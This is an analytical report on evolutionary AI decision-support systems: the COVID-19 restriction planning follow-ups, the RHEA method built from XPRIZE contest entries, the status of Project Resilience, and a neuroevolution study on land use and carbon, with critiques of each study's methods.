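The researchers compared their evolved plans with what governments had done in 50 two-month periods. On average, they found a plan with the same number of infections at 47.1 percent lower cost, or one with 68.8 percent fewer infections at the same cost. In 47 of the 50 cases, the evolved plans compared well even with the infections that countries had reported. But the model that predicted infections under these plans had also been used to select them, so the figures probably overstate the benefit. The team warned that its forecasts could become unreliable after two months and recommended using them for 30 to 45 days, with regular updates. It also built a web tool for Slovenia, but its study does not describe any decisions made using the tool.

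The study also shows how much the advice depends on the model. In the JSI team's model, canceling public events was the most important measure. In Valencia's analysis of Cognizant's Predictor, the same measure was one of the least important. Both models had learned from the Oxford tracker. The two analyses measured importance in different ways, so some disagreement is expected, but a health minister would get opposite impressions of the measure from them.

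In June 2025, the team published *Balancing health and socioeconomic impacts* in *PLOS ONE*, a follow-up that examined how much of the cost of restrictions in 17 countries from March 2020 to April 2021 was unnecessary. The team defined unnecessary cost as the difference between the cost of a country's actual measures and that of the least costly plan that, according to the model, would have led to the same number of infections. The study measured cost on a combined social and economic scale, on which applying all 12 measures at full strength cost about 10.

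| Country | Cost of actual measures | Unnecessary cost, standard weights | Unnecessary cost, weights fitted to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5.42 | 2.27 | 1.06 |
| Sweden | 4.64 | 2.58 | 1.46 |
| Italy | 8.10 | 3.70 | 1.77 |
| United States | 8.02 | 4.39 | 2.25 |
| United Kingdom | 7.05 | 4.25 | 2.26 |

With standard weights, between 42 and 60 percent of the cost was unnecessary in every country studied. Workplace closures contributed most and were the most overused measure, while testing and contact tracing were the most underused. In contrast, Cognizant advised in May 2020 that workplace limits should be among those kept longest. The findings differ partly because the JSI team assigned workplace closures by far the highest cost, well above school closures, whereas under summed stringency the two had the same maximum cost.

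The cost estimates are doubtful. In the study, the estimated economic cost of Italy's measures is 40 percent of GDP over the period, but Italy's GDP fell by only about 9 percent in 2020. The figures are more useful for comparing measures than for judging how much money a government wasted.

The last column of the table needs even more caution. The team acknowledges that its cost weights assume governments chose rationally for their own populations. It searched for the weights that made each country's record look as close to optimal as possible, so a country that rarely required masks, for example, would tend to get a high cost for masks. This procedure was bound to lower the unnecessary cost, even if a government had made a mistake.

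### RHEA: evolving the contestants' ideas

Cognizant's researchers also continued working with the contest entries. Part of the phase 2 scoring had measured how useful each team's Prescriptors were as a starting point for further evolution. Meyerson and colleagues developed this into a four-step method called RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI), which they published in 2024.

1. **Define** the problem so that every expert's solution takes the same inputs and gives the same kind of output.
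2. **Gather** the solutions. Here these were the 169 Prescriptors, which included hand-written rules, epidemic models and machine learning systems.
3. **Distill** each one into a neural network. The researchers recorded what a Prescriptor recommended in many situations and trained a network to imitate it, using 212,400 examples per Prescriptor.
4. **Evolve** the copies. The researchers put all 169 into a starting population of 200, filled the remaining places with random networks and ran ESP as usual.

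The third step matters because evolution cannot easily combine a set of rules with an epidemic model, but it can combine two neural networks with the same structure.

In each of 10 trials, the researchers ran evolution for 100 generations to plan 90 days of measures, starting February 12, 2021, for the 20 regions with the most deaths. RHEA improved on about 75 percent of the best copied solutions, judged on cases and stringency together. It also did better than evolution that started from random networks. Its plans tended to use fewer measures but change them more often, sometimes in a weekly rhythm. Portugal and France had used such a rhythm for a time, according to the paper.

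The human entries clearly gave evolution a better start. In a separate artificial problem with a known answer, RHEA found all the best trade-offs by combining three partial solutions, while evolution alone did not reliably find them all. The researchers designed that problem to contain the kinds of interaction that RHEA exploits, but it shows how the method can work.

In the version run for the contest, three of the 22 teams accounted for about half the ancestry of the evolving population. Some entries that had scored poorly on their own still contributed a lot, which Meyerson and colleagues take as a reason to collect a wide range of ideas.

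The paper's claim that RHEA found more effective policies than human experts is much harder to support. RHEA's search relied on Cognizant's Predictor, which also scored the resulting policies, so its high score is weak evidence for the same reason as the original Prescriptors' scores. No region tried the policies. The abstract describes the evaluation as "based on real-world data", but that data was used only to train the Predictor and set the starting conditions.

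The comparison also used copies of the entries rather than the originals. The copies' rankings on cases and cost correlated at about 0.7 with those of the originals, which is good but far from perfect. Some of RHEA's advantage may therefore come from recovering performance lost in the copying.

RHEA's score of nearly 100 percent is an estimate of how often decision-makers would choose its plans, but no decision-makers took part. The researchers assumed that each government would keep its measures as strict as they were on the starting date. They then pooled the solutions from all the methods, kept the best according to the Predictor, and counted how often the solution closest to a government's level of strictness came from RHEA. Since RHEA had supplied the vast majority of the remaining solutions, a score near 100 percent was almost guaranteed. A decision-maker might reject a plan because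 it changes every week or because voters would not accept it.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They gave all measures equal costs and say a real user would need local estimates. They warn that the Predictor's errors can build up over time and recommend adding uncertainty estimates and human checks. Copying may also fail when an expert's model relies on data the network doesn't receive. They had not yet tested RHEA with users, a step they call "political and civil, rather than computational".

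## What is Project Resilience, and what did its land-use system find?

Project Resilience grew out of the XPRIZE contest. Its founders wanted a permanent public platform where outsiders could contribute data, Predictors and Prescriptors for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a list of targets for 2030 on subjects such as poverty, health and climate. Governments could then compare the models and use the best ones. AI Commons' *Project Resilience*, an early outline of the plan, describes a free online service that would always be available and help each area find its own best route to the goals.

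The project started under ITU's Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons. Its chair was Amir Banifatemi, the XPRIZE executive who had noticed the COVID-19 demo. Volunteers began work in 2022 in three groups. According to ITU, one would build a first working version of the platform, another would write data guidelines and standards, and the third would identify potential users and their needs. Lee (2021), who led the data group, lists Miikkulainen and Babak Hodjat as leaders of the platform group. Hodjat, Cognizant's chief AI officer, co-wrote the first COVID-19 paper.

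### Plans and results

The platform group began with more than 20 volunteers and hoped to launch in 2023 or 2024, according to *Building a Decision-Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues* (Miikkulainen, Banifatemi and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop in Geneva. The table compares ITU's list of planned deliverables with the public Project Resilience website and the team's published land-use study.

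| Planned | Publicly available |
|---|---|
| A system that draws on other organizations' data | Demos that use outside datasets and simulators |
| An interface for submitting models | A template, and a shared directory where contributors add a project file |
| Code to score and compare outside models | Comparisons of the team's own models |
| A portal to display the comparisons | A list of projects, sorted by development goal |
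| Combined models that pool several Predictors or Prescriptors | Code for pooling, which the land-use study did not use |
| Guidelines for contributing data | Guidelines on the website |

So far, the platform is closer to a collection of demos, mostly from one team, than to the service AI Commons described. Cognizant's *Build and apply AI to address global challenges* lists three projects: the COVID-19 system, the land-use system and a tool for climate policy. The climate tool uses En-ROADS, an online simulator from the nonprofit Climate Interactive that lets users change policies such as a carbon price and see the effect on global temperature. UT Austin's *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use*, a 2025 news article, explains that Miikkulainen's team wants users to choose a temperature target instead and use an evolutionary algorithm to search for policies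 that meet it.

A fourth project uses a crop growth simulator to recommend when to irrigate fields and how much mulch to use. Its page, Project Resilience's *Irrigation Strategy Optimization*, still lists contact with agricultural decision makers as a need. The page also leaves open whether the tool's main output, a soil-moisture level at which to start watering, would be useful in practice, which a farmer could have told the team before it built anything.

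The organizers knew that finding partners would be hard. Participants at the 2023 workshop named funding as the main resource problem and worried that officials would not adopt AI tools. Bahrain's transport and telecommunications ministry and Brazil's telecommunications regulator sent people to the workshop, but the report mentions no commitment to use the platform.

### Status in 2026

Project Resilience's parent initiative at ITU, the Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons, has probably ended. ITU's page *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons* now uses the past tense for what the initiative "provided". This is weak evidence by itself, since another copy of the page still uses the present tense. But Scarabino (2026), in *AI for Good Member States Briefing*, also leaves the initiative out when listing ITU's global initiatives on health, food systems and natural hazards.

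Cognizant still presents Project Resilience as open to everyone. In March 2025, Hodjat published a tutorial and invited people to contribute (*Introducing the Project Resilience Walkthrough*, 2025). Banifatemi, who had also joined Cognizant by then or soon after, wrote in the company's *Building trustworthy AI together* (2025) that its team had shown the platform and the irrigation tool at ITU's AI for Good summit that July. No clear public sign of activity has appeared since. In practice, Cognizant's AI lab appears to run the project, with little visible outside participation.

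There is also no public evidence that a government has used the platform or its land-use tool. On the earlier story about Iceland, UT Austin's article says that the Icelandic government asked Miikkulainen's team for advice on school openings in summer 2021, and that the team added data specific to Iceland to its models. This makes it more likely that the team gave advice, but the article doesn't name any official or any decision that the advice changed. In any case, these events happened before Project Resilience began.

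### Land-use data and the carbon model

The land-use system is the project's most developed result. The full study, *Discovering effective policies for land-use planning with neuroevolution* by Young, Francon and colleagues, appeared in *Environmental Data Science* in May 2025. Forests generally hold more carbon than fields, so turning farmland into forest takes carbon out of the air, but people need farmland for food and income. The researchers used ESP to look for policies that save as much carbon and change as little land as possible.

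Their land-use history came from LUH2, a dataset that estimates how people used land in each year since 850. LUH2 divides the world into cells measuring a quarter of a degree on each side, or about 28 kilometers at the equator. For each cell, it gives the share of land in eight categories:

- primary forest and other primary vegetation, which people have not disturbed
- secondary forest and other secondary vegetation, which is recovering from farming or logging
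- cropland
- managed pasture
- rangeland, where animals graze on natural vegetation
- urban areas

The carbon figures came from BLUE, a "bookkeeping" model that assigns a carbon content to each kind of vegetation and soil and calculates how much carbon a change in land use releases or absorbs. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific estimate of the world's emissions, uses BLUE and three similar models. BLUE was too slow to score large numbers of Prescriptors, so the researchers ran it on land-use changes from 1850 to 2022 and trained a faster Predictor to approximate its results.

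This avoids two problems of the COVID-19 system. BLUE calculates emissions directly from each change in land use, so the Predictor doesn't have to separate the effect of a policy from the circumstances that led a government to adopt it. The Predictor also makes only one estimate per decision, so errors don't build up from day to day. But because the Predictor imitates BLUE, it can only be as good as BLUE, which assumes carbon levels from the recent past and leaves out fires, droughts and the effects of a warmer climate.

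The study also counts all the carbon a new forest will absorb as if it were absorbed in the year of planting. Absorption actually takes decades, although clearing a forest can release carbon quickly. A government with a target for 2035 would therefore get much less carbon removal from planting by then than the tool's figures suggest.

### What the Prescriptor decides

For each cell, the Prescriptor receives 12 numbers: the eight land shares, latitude, longitude, the cell's area and the year. It returns new shares for the five categories it may change. It isn't allowed to change primary vegetation, because people can't recreate it after destroying it, or cities, because other authorities plan them for other reasons. The network is tiny, with fewer than 300 weights.

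Evolution minimized emissions per hectare and the percentage of land changed, each averaged across cells. The percentage of land changed stands in for economic cost, much as summed stringency did for COVID-19. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* explains that the economic effects of changing land use are hard to predict.

In the online demo, a user picks a cell, chooses a trade-off and can then edit the recommendation. For one cell in Britain, the system recommended replacing some cropland and pasture with forest and rangeland, which would change 29 percent of the land and save 26 metric tons of carbon per hectare. A full cell in Britain covers more than 40,000 hectares, so such a plan would affect over 10,000 hectares, probably with many owners. The system has no data on who the owners are or whether they would agree.

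### Choosing a Predictor

The researchers compared three kinds of Predictor: a linear regression, a random forest (which averages the answers of many decision trees) and a neural network. They trained them on data up to 2011 and tested them on about 2.4 million cases from 2012 to 2021. To save time, they trained the worldwide random forest only on data from 1982 onward. Young, Francon and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the same title, give these average errors for the models trained on worldwide data, in metric tons of carbon per hectare:

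| Predictor | Western Europe | South America | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| Random forest | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.045 |
| Neural network | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

The random forest was the most accurate worldwide, but the team chose the neural network. A random forest averages the results of similar past cases, so it can't predict a saving larger than any in its training data. Prescriptors often recommend much larger changes than people have made in a single year, and the random forest gave low estimates for all of them.

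That was a sensible reason to reject the random forest, but it also means that the error figures are weak evidence of how well the neural network does its main task. The test measured accuracy on changes that actually happened, and few of those were large. The policies the team later compared save 12 to 18 tons per hectare on average, hundreds of times the network's average error of 0.050, so a planner can't judge from that error how far off a forecast of 18 might be.

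To check large changes, the researchers used each model to predict the effect of switching a cell completely from one use to another. All three models generally ranked forest best for carbon, then pasture, then crops. One of the journal's reviewers objected that all three could agree and still be wrong. The published paper notes that the ranking also generally matches BLUE's, which is a better argument. However, a correct ranking of land uses doesn't guarantee correct amounts, and the Prescriptor's choice of which cells to change most depends on the amounts.

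In an example from the paper's appendix, the neural network wrongly predicted that converting natural vegetation to crops would release a lot of carbon in northern Africa and Australia's Great Victoria Desert, where there is little carbon to release. This error can't affect the recommendations directly, because the system can't recommend converting that vegetation, but similar errors elsewhere could. The team could have checked for such errors by running BLUE on the evolved policies, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It also gives no uncertainty ranges for the forecasts, although the project's code includes the RIO technique from the COVID-19 work.

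### Evolved policies against simple rules

Evolution ran for 100 generations with 100 Prescriptors in each. The researchers added two hand-designed networks to the first generation, one trained to change nothing and the other to turn as much land as possible into forest. They took this idea from RHEA, the method for evolving experts' solutions. RHEA won the Humies competition in summer 2025, according to UT Austin.

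Without the two hand-designed networks, "do nothing" and "plant trees everywhere", even 10 runs of evolution failed to find good policies that change only a little land, which are the most realistic ones. Adding 19 more hand-designed networks brought no significant improvement. Neither strategy takes deep expertise, so the result mainly shows that evolution had trouble reaching the ends of the Pareto front by itself.

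The team compared the evolved policies with two simple rules that turn land into forest up to a fixed limit per cell. The Even Heuristic takes the same proportion of every available land type. The Perfect Heuristic starts with the type whose conversion saves the most carbon according to the linear Predictor, then moves on to the next. These are the results for policies that change about a fifth of the land:

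| Policy | Land changed | Carbon saved per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Even Heuristic | 19.8% | 12 tons |
| Perfect Heuristic | 19.8% | 14 tons |
| Evolved Prescriptor | 19.7% | 18 tons |

The evolved policies also offered better trade-offs overall. They scored 0.616 on a measure of how much of the range of trade-offs each method covers, compared with 0.566 for the Perfect Heuristic and 0.512 for the Even Heuristic (higher is better). The heuristics did slightly better when little land changed use, and all the methods gave similar results when nearly all the land became forest.

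The evolved Prescriptor in the table beat the Perfect Heuristic on both goals in only 1 of 24,204 test cases. It still did better on average because it made large changes where they saved the most carbon and small changes elsewhere.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose two cells of equal size would save 50 and 10 tons of carbon per hectare if fully converted to forest, and that partial conversion saves a proportional amount. Converting 10 percent of each cell saves 5 tons per hectare in the first and 1 in the second, for an average of 3. Converting 20 percent of the first cell and none of the second uses the same amount of land but saves 10 tons per hectare in the first and none in the second, for an average of 5.

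The simple rules could not do this. In the comparison above, the Perfect Heuristic had a limit of 35 percent in every cell, though its average was lower because some cells had less land available to convert. It could choose which land to convert within a cell, but could not transfer unused allowance to another cell. The evolved Prescriptor had no limit on any single cell.

The team attributes the evolved policies' advantage to nonlinear relationships between land use and carbon. But the invented example is linear, and concentrating the change still does better. A fairer baseline, requiring no evolution, would use the same neural Predictor to estimate the saving in each cell, then convert the best cells first until it reached the limit on total land. The team did not test such a rule, so their results support concentrating change but do not show that neuroevolution is needed to choose where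 to make it.

### Cost, food and displaced farming

The evolved policies mostly turn cropland into forest and leave dry rangeland alone. They recommend the largest changes in some of the world's most productive farming areas, such as the US Midwest, South and Southeast Asia, continental Europe and the Pampas of South America.

The choice of cost measure helps explain this. A hectare of Iowa cornfield counts the same as a hectare of dry scrub, although the cornfield costs far more to take out of use. In the invented example, the first cell saves five times as much carbon per hectare as the second. If its land also cost more than five times as much, the second cell would save more carbon per dollar. Good growing conditions tend to raise both the price of farmland and the amount of carbon a forest can store there, so a realistic cost measure could move much of the recommended change elsewhere.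 Young and colleagues suggest using regional costs for each type of conversion in future work.

A peer reviewer called it very unrealistic to leave food production unconstrained, and the published paper includes an experiment with a third goal of changing as little cropland as possible. In that experiment, some evolved policies beat the Perfect Heuristic on all three goals. The policy that the paper examines in detail converts more pasture and slightly less cropland than the heuristic.

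This addition is useful because a government can now decide, before choosing a policy, how much cropland it is willing to lose. But cropland area is a poor measure of food production, because the data combine all crops into one category and don't include yields, and pasture produces food too. The policies that spared more cropland also generally did worse on the original two goals.

The system also treats each cell separately. If a country turns fields into forest and its people still need the same amount of food, farmers elsewhere may clear land to grow it. That could release much of the carbon the policy was supposed to save, especially if they clear primary forest. The Prescriptor can't recommend clearing primary forest, but the model doesn't represent farmers who clear it in response to the Prescriptor's advice.

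No single authority plans land use for the whole world. The gains come from changing land use much more in some places than in others, so the countries with the most suitable land would bear most of the burden. The system has no way to compensate them.

### Reception

An earlier, shorter version, *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2023), won the "Best Pathway to Impact" award at a climate change workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The award recognized the project's promise, since no government had used the system.

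The most detailed outside assessment is in the peer reviews published with the 2025 paper. One reviewer found the approach innovative and asked for more discussion of earlier work. The other supported the idea of a fast imitation of BLUE but called the system "at-best a prototype" and warned that it could lead to "potentially disastrous land-planning decisions" if people misunderstood it. This reviewer also questioned using LUH2 for local advice, because it is designed for simplified reconstructions of land use over many centuries.

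The editor asked for major revisions. The published version describes the system as a proof of concept and states that the cells are coarse for local recommendations and that changing land use alone can't bring emissions to net zero. The critical reviewer then approved it, while noting their own lack of expertise in machine learning.

UT Austin's article, published the same day as the paper, is less careful. It says legislators can use the tool to explore how incentives such as tax credits for landowners would change land use. The tool can estimate how much carbon a given change in land use would save, but it has no data on how landowners respond to tax credits.
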